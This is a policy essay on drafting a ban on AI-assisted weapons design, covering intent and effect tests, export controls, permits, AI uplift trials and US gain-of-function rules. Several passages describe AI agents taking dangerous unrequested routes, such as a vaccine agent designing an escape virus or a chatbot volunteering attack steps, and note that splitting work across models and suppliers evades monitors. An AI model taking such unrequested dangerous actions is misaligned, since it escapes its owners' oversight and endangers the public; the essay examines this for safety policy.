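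Governments also fund medical research and biodefence in the same laboratory. According to Hindustan Times, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab is meant to speed up the discovery of medicines and vaccines and to ensure that AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. To prevent misuse, its staff will presumably have to find out how AI models could help someone build a weapon, which may mean running searches that would look alarming anywhere else. A ban would need to permit these searches, but a hostile laboratory could describe its work in much the same way.

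### Harmless steps in a dangerous sequence

A reviewer can judge every step of a project correctly and still misjudge the project, because the cause for concern may lie in the research trajectory, the sequence of questions, designs and experiments. Suppose a team asks a chatbot to summarise what scientists know about a disease, uses a design tool to predict how changes in one protein would affect infection, orders DNA and hires an outside laboratory to run a test. Honest groups do all of these things. The project would be concerning if each choice made the disease worse and none of the work led toward a treatment, but someone who saw only the DNA order couldn't tell.

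Optimisation makes this harder because the plan changes with the results. When GPT-5 was looking for cheaper ways to make proteins, nobody could have listed the mixtures for the sixth round before the robots had measured those from the fifth. A committee approving such a project at the start would be approving a method of choosing experiments, without seeing most of the experiments. The project could then drift a long way through adjustments that were each a reasonable response to the latest data, and the staff might be unable to say when the work stopped being ordinary medicine.

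Someone hiding their intentions could also divide the work. In August, RAND (2026) announced a strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks, which argues that monitors need to find patterns of activity that are alarming as a whole but look harmless in pieces. Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, gives the example of people who try different AI models, approach several DNA suppliers and buy materials from separate vendors. Each company would see an ambiguous customer at most. A model's developer normally cannot see what the same person asked a competitor's model, and might see nothing at all if the person downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can copy and run privately.

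Honest research is divided in the same way, so the division is not suspicious in itself. Universities collaborate across borders, and drug companies send much of their testing to contractors. If somebody split up a weapons project to disguise it, most of the participants might sincerely believe they were working on a medicine. A prosecutor who had to prove intent and examined the contractors one at a time would find that only the organiser meant to make a weapon. Splitting the work among AI systems would leave even fewer witnesses, because a software agent given a narrow task has no colleague who might ask what the results are for.

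RAND proposes pooling the records through shared infrastructure that "no single company, agency, or nation can build alone", and describes today's safeguards as fragmented and not designed to work together. This is a sensible response to the problem, but the system does not exist, so RAND's confidence that the combined signals would form a clear warning is still a prediction. Pooled records would also show many innocent coincidences, because a university with a large virology department may use several models and a dozen suppliers in a normal month. False alarms could take up much of the monitors' time. Companies would also have to share details of their customers' unpublished research, and some of those customers would be competing to patent the same drug.

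### Dangerous routes that nobody requested

GPT-5's unrequested search for substitute ingredients in the protein project was harmless, but similar behaviour in a research agent could be dangerous. An agent instructed to develop a long-lasting vaccine might first start designing a virus to find out what kind could defeat the vaccine. Its owner would have given a permitted instruction and might not notice the virus work for some time.

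There is no public evidence that anything like this has led to a biological weapon. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained materials for one, run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent or released a pathogen. It treats the danger as serious but not yet realised. It still argues that nobody should call an AI agent safe merely because no one has asked it to do harm, and that developers should find out whether it can recognise, resist and report a dangerous path that arises from a permissible goal.

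The nearest thing to a documented case comes from David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests AI products for their makers. He told the New York Times that a chatbot had offered extra steps toward an attack without prompting. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he said, as quoted by SFist. This is good evidence that a model can offer harmful material unasked, but much weaker evidence about research agents, because Relman was deliberately testing whether the chatbot would help with an attack. He had already set it on a harmful route, whereas the vaccine agent in the example would have left a harmless one. In response to the Times report, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that such outputs reflect public information and do not enable harm in the real world.

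Agents would also need some technical competence to go wrong in this way. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven language-model agents could choose and operate specialist biological software. The agents managed the first interactions. The researchers concluded that this could lower the expertise a malicious user needs, and recommended separate tests of whether agents can design things with the tools. The study tested ability, so it does not show how often an agent with a harmless task would use such software for something dangerous.

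King warns that AI scientists could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". In the protein project, people bought the new ingredients, so they had a chance to object. They would lose that chance in a laboratory that let an agent order its own supplies. There may be no known cases partly because few agents have had such freedom so far, and companies seldom publish the full records of those that have.

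Nobody in this scenario wants a weapon, which makes it hard to cover with a ban that depends on purpose. If someone noticed the dangerous designs and let the agent continue, a court could hold the owner responsible for what followed. For anything earlier, the court would have to find that the owner was negligent in setting up or supervising the system. An inspector who checked only the original instruction would find nothing wrong. The evidence would be in the agent's plans, tool use and intermediate results, which could run to many thousands of pages for a long project.

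### How far a design is from a weapon

In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra describes getting information out of a model as "one small step on what would be a long pathway" to an attack. The remaining stages she lists would be obtaining materials; designing, building and testing the agent; turning it into a weapon; and releasing it. Each has its own obstacles. She adds that researchers find it very hard to test the risk across the whole pathway, so they rely on snapshots of particular stages.

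The most thorough study so far examined the step from written instructions to laboratory work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to carry out successful experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory between June and August 2025. All participants could use the internet, and a random half (77 people) could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests. Together, the tasks imitated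 producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Participants received goals but no protocols. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about which group was better off. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. At the much lower actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result doesn't show that the models were useless either.

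The group with AI did slightly better on other measures in the trial. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest, and warned against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI models could do.

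On tasks that need only a computer, novices gained far more. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them. On three of the four tests that allowed the comparison, novices with language models also beat experts who had only the internet.

One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and cannot easily write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery and notes that students sometimes need more than fifty attempts before they can transfer a small amount of liquid properly. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show a technique that text cannot.

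The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. The 2025 models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. Joe Torres, a senior member of the trial team, also says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", and a beginner is badly placed to spot such mistakes.

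The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Laboratory practice takes time whatever software people use, but advice can improve with each new model, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate answers. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was available only for the trial's last two weeks and is now more than a year old. However, the new analysis compared only advice and did not test another group of beginners in a laboratory, so it cannot show how many more would have finished with the better answers.

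Some of SecureBio's scientists think biosecurity specialists have relied too much on beginners' inexperience. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But more than nine in ten participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the work.

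None of this measures what happens after somebody succeeds in the laboratory. The trial used a known virus, so nobody had to invent or improve one, and it stopped well short of anything like a weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. They evidently expected other obstacles to reduce much of the advantage, though their answer is an informed guess. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effects in the real world.

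How much a design helps also depends on who has it. A novice with a file of predicted toxins still lacks nearly everything else on Guerra's list. A state laboratory already has trained staff, equipment and materials, so a good design might be the one thing it is missing. If the test is material help toward a weapon, the same file could meet it when the laboratory has the file but not when the novice does. A legislature could base the test on what a capable laboratory can do, but the ban would then cover a great many medical projects at the stage of a computer prediction. Basing it on what a novice can do would exclude the searches most useful to a government weapons programme.

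## Can the ban be defined by the purpose of the system?

A vaccine group and a weapons group can run the same search and get the same files for different purposes, so a drafter may want to define the offence by purpose. The weapons conventions do this through the general-purpose criterion. A ban on AI systems would need its own wording, and small differences in that wording change whom a court could convict.

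Three hypothetical defendants help to compare the options. The first is a weapons designer who downloads a molecule generator and searches for a poison he means to use. The second is a drug company searching for a medicine, whose system keeps returning extremely toxic candidates without anyone stopping it. The third is the publisher of the generator the designer downloaded, which thousands of honest chemists also use. The publisher has never searched for anything harmful.

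### What a prosecutor would have to prove

Criminal lawyers grade states of mind, and a widely used American scale comes from the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. People intend a result if it is their conscious aim. They act knowingly if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause the result, even if they don't want it. They are reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. A drafter can also ignore the defendant's state of mind and define the ban by how the system was built ("designed or adapted for") or by what it was set to do or actually did ("objective or effect").

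The table shows whom each test would catch if the forbidden result were a design that materially helps someone to make a weapon.

| Test | What the prosecutor must prove | Weapons designer | Drug company | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defendant wanted the search to help make a weapon | Yes | No | No |
| Knowledge | The defendant was practically certain that the search would produce such designs | Yes | Only if staff understood the results | Rarely |
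| Recklessness | The defendant saw a serious risk of such designs and took it without good reason | Yes | If somebody noticed | Perhaps, after a clear warning |
| "Designed or adapted for" | Somebody built or altered the system for finding such designs | Only if he altered it | No | No |
| "Objective or effect" | The system was set to find such designs, or found them | Yes | Yes | Possibly |

An intent test protects honest scientists best, because prosecutors must prove that the designer meant the system to help develop weapons. But intent is hard to prove. If a designer works alone and writes nothing down, the only evidence is the scoring function and the results, which might resemble those of a defence laboratory.

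A knowledge test covers people who foresee the weapon without wanting it. But it also gives the drug company a reason not to read its results, since staff who never open them don't know what they contain. The US Supreme Court addressed deliberate ignorance of this kind in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed from criminal law. It held that a defendant counts as knowing a fact if he believes it highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. This is only a partial answer, because a company that was merely too busy to read its output would not meet that standard. If the publisher has enough users, it may be practically certain that one will misuse the program someday. A court that accepted this as knowledge would be punishing publishers for having many users, so the law would have to require knowledge of a particular user or project.

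Recklessness fits the drug company better. A chemist's e-mail warning that the search had drifted toward toxic compounds, followed by a manager's decision to carry on, would be strong evidence. The company could reply that the toxic candidates were a by-product of promising work on a cancer drug, which might justify the risk. If nobody noticed, the company was at most negligent, and only if a reasonable company would have noticed. The publisher's position would depend largely on its own tests. If they had shown that the program readily designed poisons and the publisher released it anyway, a court might well call that reckless, although the benefit to thousands of chemists would count in the publisher's favour.

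The wording "designed or adapted for" lets an inspector look for evidence in the code, the training data and the record of changes. The designer is guilty if he rewrote the scoring. He might not be guilty if he typed his request to a research agent or ran a vaccine group's program for predicting immune escape, because he altered nothing in either case. The word "for" also makes the definition depend on purpose again. Chemists design toxicity models for finding poisons, but their aim is to keep poisons out of medicines.

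"Objective or effect" is the widest test because meeting either half is enough. Under "effect", the prosecutor would not have to prove anything about the state of mind of the drug company, or of the vaccine group, whose list of dangerous viral variants could also help a weapons designer.

### How AI laws treat purpose

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, relies heavily on intent. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime. Other provisions require an intent to discriminate unlawfully, which a discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove. For child sexual abuse material and unlawful sexual deepfakes, the developer must have acted with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing them. A weapons ban based on intent would not cover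 the drug company or the publisher. If it required "sole intent", it might also miss a weapons designer who could show that he had hoped to find a medicine in the same search.

The European Union's AI Act defines one of its bans by either aim or effect. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting someone's behaviour, as quoted in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The system must also impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and the distortion must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. These conditions stop the word "effect" from covering every persuasive advertisement. An explanatory recital, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, adds that an intention to distort behaviour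 cannot always be assumed when the distortion comes from factors outside the system.

A weapons ban could copy this structure, but the harm condition would be awkward. A list of predicted poisons hurts nobody while it sits on a server, and how likely it is to hurt someone later depends on who obtains it. If the ban kept the condition, "effect" would add little until somebody was close to an attack, but without the condition the wording would cover a great deal of medical research.

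The EU's newest prohibitions distinguish between the supplier of a system and its user. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two kinds of AI output to Article 5 of the AI Act: child sexual abuse material, and realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent. The regulation entered into force in July, and the two prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

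A supplier breaks the new rule if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier also breaks it if the system's design makes the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. This second ground applies only if people can get the material without "significant technical modification". A user breaks the rule only by using the system for the purpose of making the material. The recitals confirm that the European Union did not mean to cover accidental output, even from a system that should have had better safeguards.

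If legislators wrote a weapons ban this way, they could hold the publisher responsible without proving a harmful aim. That responsibility would depend largely on whether rewriting a scoring function is a "significant technical modification". When Collaborations Pharmaceuticals altered its drug-discovery software to favour toxic molecules, the program produced them within hours. The speed suggests the change was minor, but it was made by specialists working on their own software.

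Oddly, the drug company's liability could depend on whether it built or bought the system. The AI Act treats a company that builds a system for its own use as a supplier, so the drug company could be liable for leaving out safeguards. If it had bought the identical system, it would be a user without the forbidden purpose, and months of toxic output would count as accidental. To cover both cases, drafters would have to give users some duty to check their results.

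Britain has put something close to "designed or adapted for" into its criminal law. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or facilitating their creation, or to possess or supply such a thing. The thing may be a program, electronic information or a service. The maximum sentence is five years. People who possess or supply such a thing have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it, but this defence does not cover making or adapting one.

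Section 77 instead applies to anyone who runs or helps to run an internet service "with the intention of facilitating" child sexual exploitation and abuse, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A weapons law could follow Parliament in using a design test for one offence and an intent test, with a heavier penalty, for another. Ministers choose when these sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* start. Neither had come into force by 25 August 2026, so British courts have yet to interpret "make or adapt" in this setting.

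### Why images are an easier case

In November 2025 the government told the House of Lords that AI-generated child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but that models specially trained to produce them were not (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The new offence could therefore define these models by an output that Parliament had already outlawed.

Drafters of a weapons ban cannot define a system's purpose as producing an illegal output, because it is usually legal to design, own and publish a molecule or a DNA sequence. Defining the purpose as producing "weapons" would be circular. Under the conventions, a toxic chemical is a weapon only if its holder lacks a permitted purpose, so a court would have to decide what people were using the system for before it could decide what the system was for.

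A forbidden image is also easier to recognise than a dangerous molecule. The EU recitals mention content filters among the possible safeguards, and a filter can classify an image from its content alone. A filter on a molecule generator would have to predict toxicity, which would make the filter itself a dual-use tool.

The rule on sexual images of adults is a closer parallel, because the same picture can be legal or illegal depending on whether the person shown consented, which nobody can tell from the picture. For systems intended to make such images, the European Union expects suppliers to have a way of collecting and demonstrating consent. A publisher of design software could similarly ask each customer to document a legitimate project. However, consent comes from a third person who can later deny having given it, whereas a weapons designer would be vouching for himself. His statement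 would be more credible if an employer or funder had to confirm it.

### Tests from export control

Officials who license exports have long had to separate civilian technology from weapons technology. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann examines how their tests apply to AI algorithms, training data and models.

Governments list military and dual-use items by technical specification. An exporter needs a licence for software that is on a list or that is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. For technology, meaning specific information such as plans, formulae or models, the usual test is whether it is "required" to achieve the performance or functions that put the item on the list. "Catch-all" controls cover unlisted software and technology destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military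 use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

Brockmann concludes that basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that they would seldom count as "required", even if a finished model that used them needed a licence. Training data reveals more about a model's purpose, because people select, label and often enlarge the data set, and their choices increasingly reflect what the model is meant to do. The specific functions a trained model makes possible can also reveal its purpose. Classification is easiest when an arms producer has commissioned its own data set and hardest for off-the-shelf models that suit almost any task. Brockmann accepts that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models and data without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

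"Required" would suit a weapons ban because an expert can test whether the item could have reached the specified performance without the model, and doesn't need to ask about anyone's motives. But the test needs an item with a specification, and a poison that nobody has invented yet has none. "Specially designed" would cover a model trained on a data set assembled for weapons work, but usually not the publisher's general tool. Brockmann adds that some states interpret the phrase more strictly than others.

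Export controls generally exempt basic scientific research and anything "in the public domain". A developer may therefore need a licence to send a program privately to one foreign partner, but not to publish it to the whole world. The exemption protects open science, but a weapons ban that copied it would also exempt public releases, which cannot be reversed. *Double-edged tech*, a Centre for Future Generations policy brief written before September 2024, questioned how rules that exclude publicly available software could classify general-purpose AI. At that time, no widely accepted multilateral regime explicitly listed advanced AI as dual-use.

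Under the catch-all control in the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs permission for an unlisted item once the authorities have told it that the item may be intended for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Drafters could let a regulator send a publisher a similar letter about a particular customer, and a prosecutor could then easily prove that the publisher had known. This would help only with misuse that the regulator had already discovered.

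All these tests concern transfers. A weapons designer who downloads a program and runs it at home exports nothing, and even when software does cross a border, authorities have trouble detecting it.

### Grading conduct instead of proving intent

Inspectors could also stop trying to prove intent and grade a laboratory's conduct. Bijl, Cürük and Ding propose this in the INTENT framework, which NTI published in 2025 as a way of applying the Biological Weapons Convention. Inspectors would place a facility on a four-step scale, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), for each of four indicators:

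- Technical risk: high-risk agents that the facility cannot justify, or poor containment.
- Executive oversight: leadership, training, senior supervision and a biosafety committee.
- Negligence: missing records, safety plans, dual-use risk assessments or staff vetting.
- Transparency: hidden protocols, vague aims, or refusal of audits and peer review.

They could then average the scores. A facility in Tier 2 is probably peaceful but has uneven safeguards. A Tier 4 rating means there is strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. The framework assumes that the absence of critical safeguards can imply intent. Bijl and colleagues argue that governments would accept a graded score more readily than a verdict, because even a Tier 4 rating is not a direct accusation that a country is making a weapon.

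Averaging can produce the wrong order, as two imaginary facilities with invented scores show.

| Facility | Technical risk | Oversight | Negligence | Transparency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised weapons project in a well-run institute | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest but badly funded university laboratory | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The weapons project falls in Tier 2 because it keeps good records, trains its staff and has a committee. The university laboratory falls in Tier 3 because it can't afford those things. Using the worst score instead of the average would put both in Tier 4. It would be better to let a very high score for technical risk trigger a review by itself, which would flag only the weapons project. But technical risk depends more than any other indicator on judging whether the work has a peaceful justification, so inspectors would still have to answer the question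 that the framework was meant to avoid.

Bijl and colleagues expect disputes about what counts as "sufficient oversight" or "negligence", particularly since many poorer countries have different standards and fewer resources. They want to link the scheme to practical help. They concede that combining safety with security can blur the line between accidents and deliberate violations. The convention does not yet have the trained auditors and evaluation methods that the scheme needs.

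The framework would also need changes to work for AI. A search on a computer involves no samples or containment, so the technical indicator would have to cover the objective, the data and the results. The other indicators would transfer fairly well. A drug company that kept no record of changes to its scoring and never assessed the risk would rate poorly, and a regulator could act on that without deciding what the company intended. The framework would be of little use for the publisher, which runs no research facility. Even for laboratories, a poor rating is a good reason for an inspection but weak evidence in a criminal trial, where a lack of money could be mistaken for guilt.

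### How exemptions could swallow the rule

Any version of the ban needs exceptions for biodefence and for research on vaccines and antidotes. But if the law exempts work done "for protective purposes", a weapons designer will claim that he was looking for an antidote, and the prosecutor must then disprove this by proving what the designer intended. A drafter who based the ban on recklessness or effect to avoid having to prove intent would therefore bring back that requirement through the exception.

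The drafter could require the defendant to prove the exception, as the British image-generator offence does. This would help against a designer who had no documents to support their story. But it would also endanger an honest scientist who had kept poor records, and a careful designer could still prepare convincing documents.

Biodefence has already produced a dispute over purpose. In 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb to learn how such a weapon would behave. Supporters considered the project defensive, but some officials had doubted that the Biological Weapons Convention allowed it. An AI search for the worst plausible pathogen would raise the same problem, because a more realistic assessment of the threat comes closer to a usable design.

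Safety testers face a different problem because they must provoke the behaviour the law forbids. If the law banned adapting a system to find poisons and made no exception for testing, the team at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals would have committed a crime by preparing its warning.

British developers faced a similar problem with images. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that they could be criminally liable for creating illegal material even if they did so to test a model's safety. According to a UK government policy paper, developers therefore could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a repair had worked. The government responded by allowing "authorised testers" to examine models before release, as the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported. The UK government's *Crime and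 Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "Technology Testing Defence", under which a minister can permit organisations to possess image generators for this work. The EU relies instead on defences in each member state's law to protect people who test systems for child sexual abuse material, so a tester's legal protection may differ between countries.

State programmes could open the largest gap. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. If legislators added a weapons ban to Article 5 and left Article 2 unchanged, the ban would not apply to a defence ministry searching for a new toxin, and a private laboratory might claim the research exclusion. The British image-generator offence has a narrower defence for members of the intelligence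 agencies, who do not need prior permission but must prove that they acted for the purposes of one of their agency's functions.

The ban would probably have to include some exception for governments' work on nuclear weapons, because the recognised nuclear powers would be very unlikely to sign a ban on designing their own warheads. The biological and chemical weapons conventions give no state such an exception, so a general exemption for national security would let governments use AI for work they have already promised not to do.

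### What prior authorisation would change

Under a permit system, the exception would apply only if an independent body had approved the project before it began. At a trial, the prosecutor would show that the search needed a permit and that the defendant had none, so the weapons designer's story about an antidote would no longer matter. The drug company would have to apply once the rules covered its search, and somebody would then have to look at the results. A safety tester would know before starting whether the work was legal.

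The Chemical Weapons Convention already sets advance limits on one exception to its ban. A state may make the most dangerous listed chemicals for protective research, but it must declare the facilities, open them to inspectors and never hold more than a tonne of these chemicals in total. A weight limit can't apply to an AI search, so a permit would have to limit things such as the objective, the software, who sees the results and how long the laboratory keeps them. A project that changed its objective would need fresh approval. Since an AI system may adjust its own sub-goals every few hours, the permit would also have to define which changes require approval.

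Permits also have drawbacks. During an epidemic, a vaccine group could lose weeks waiting for an answer unless the licensing body had approved whole classes of work beforehand. Applicants would have to reveal unpublished research, and the licensing body's files would be valuable to spies. If a government licensed its own secret laboratories, other states would have little reason to trust the permits unless outsiders could examine at least some of them.

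Laboratories would also have to know when to apply for a permit. The rule would have to specify a feature of the search or its results that a scientist can recognise without knowing what anyone intends to do with them. It cannot depend on a weapons purpose, because no applicant would admit to one. It also cannot cover every search that predicts toxicity, because every drug company would then need a permit for its ordinary work.

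## Can the ban be defined by a list of dangerous results?

A scientist can recognise some dangerous results without knowing their intended use. A virus that has begun to spread more easily between people is dangerous whether it came from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. For two decades American officials have used lists of such results to decide which biological research needs special oversight, and in July 2026 the US government turned its list into a ban on federal funding. The lists cover only biology, and their drafters mostly had laboratory experiments in mind, but the lists still show how scientists and officials cope with this kind of definition.

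### From seven experiments to a funding ban

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven "experiments of concern". These would show how to make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, increase its virulence, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it possible to use an agent as a weapon. The committee wanted experts to discuss such experiments before anyone carried them out, but it did not propose to forbid them.

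The government adapted the list for its rules on dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research that someone could "directly misapply" to cause significant harm. The rules applied to federal agencies from 2012, and a 2014 policy extended them to the institutions they fund. A project needed review if it used one of 15 named agents and toxins and produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be anticipated to produce one of seven effects. The government dropped the Fink committee's item on weapons and added two others: making a population more susceptible to an agent, and recreating an extinct agent. NTI criticised the framework for covering so few agents that it missed much of the research with dual-use implications.

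Guidance issued in 2017 covered any pathogen likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill, if someone had enhanced its transmissibility or virulence. It did not list specific agents. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) policy based on this guidance required funding agencies to refer proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" such pathogens for extra review.

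A 2024 policy combined the two systems and lengthened the agent list. It would have sent more studies to special review, although Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. Its starting date was May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*. That month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July.

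| Rules | Agents covered | Results listed | How likely the result must be | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | No fixed list | Seven | The experiment "would" produce it | Expert discussion |
| DURC policies, 2012 and 2014 | 15 | Seven | Produced, intended or "reasonably anticipated" | Review and a risk plan |
| Pandemic-pathogen guidance, 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Greater transmissibility or virulence | "Reasonably anticipated", without a definition | Extra review before funding |
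| 2024 policy | A longer list, plus any potential pandemic pathogen | Nine, plus four for pandemic pathogens | "Reasonably anticipated", meaning a "non-trivial likelihood" | Review and a risk plan |
| 2026 policy | Any biological agent | Seven | Sought, achieved or a "substantial risk" | No federal funding |

The seven results in the 2026 policy are almost the same as those of 2012. Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, traces most of them to the Fink report, which he calls "excellent yet neglected". He is a virologist who writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for strict limits on such work, and he welcomed the new policy.

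The larger changes are in the agents covered and what happens to a project that matches the list. When a match only led to a review, an item that was too broad meant some extra time and paperwork for scientists, but under the 2026 policy they could lose the project.

### What the 2026 definition covers

Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. The U.S. Government now refuses to fund the part that it calls dangerous. A project falls into this category if it works with a biological agent, "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result, and could have "significant negative societal consequences". The listed results are:

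- making the agent more harmful;
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
- making it resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or helping it evade detection;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- generating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

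The term "biological agent" covers almost everything that microbiologists study. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a law firm analysis in Mondaq, points out that the rules could apply to any agent, whereas earlier rules mostly covered specified pathogens. The definition includes microbes and their components if they can harm a human, animal, plant "or other living organism", or spoil food or materials. Read literally, it covers bread mould, because it spoils food. It also covers the AI-designed viruses that kill *E. coli*, because a bacterium is a living organism.

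Several of the results are routine aims in medicine. Researchers adapt human viruses to infect mice for drug testing, which changes the viruses' host range. A manufacturer may want to make a live vaccine more stable so that it survives transport. The 2012 list exempted work on immunity that had a "clinical or agricultural justification". The 2026 list has no such exemption, but under a footnote, reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm.

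The lists of agents and results are so broad that the consequences test has to exclude most harmless work. The policy defines significant consequences as substantial damage to a critical system such as public health, farming, the economy or the environment. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Work on bread mould, mouse-adapted viruses or a virus that kills only *E. coli* would usually not meet this definition. However, the definition does not specify whether reviewers should assume that the agent escapes. A reviewer who assumes an escape will find far more projects dangerous than one who trusts the laboratory's containment.

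The word "seeks" also raises some of the same problems as defining the ban by purpose. A project "seeks" a result if its staff want it, or perhaps if a program they run gives higher scores for it. The vaccine group that ranks viral variants by how well they escape immunity uses a program that rewards escape, but its staff want a better vaccine. "Achieves" avoids this problem because it also covers accidental results, but it applies only once the result exists.

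### How much risk is substantial?

The policy sorts research into three grades by how likely it is to produce a listed result. It bans funding for research with a substantial risk of producing one, if the consequences could be serious. Research that "could potentially result in" one is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, which agencies may fund after an independent federal body has reviewed it. Research less likely to produce one needs no special review.

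The policy does not define "substantial risk". It does define "has the potential", which means that relevant experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". This excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy used the same explanation for "reasonably anticipated". It probably now sets the lower limit of the middle category, although that category uses slightly different wording, "could potentially result". The policy does not specify the upper limit, where prohibition replaces review. Suppose experts agree that a project has a 20% chance of making a virus more transmissible. A reviewer who thinks a substantial risk begins at 10% would refuse the project, while one who thinks it begins at 50% would send it for review.

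A computer search makes the estimate harder still, because it considers so many candidates. If each has a probability p = 0.001 of having a listed property, the chance that at least one of n candidates has it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 1% for ten candidates and 63% for a thousand. A reviewer who considered one typical candidate would therefore call a listed result highly unlikely, even if the whole search would probably produce one. The formula assumes that candidates are independent, but in an optimisation each round builds on the best results of the last, so the chance could rise quickly if the score rewards the dangerous property or something correlated with it. A rule for AI systems would therefore have to apply its threshold to the whole search.

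### How reviewers have applied such lists

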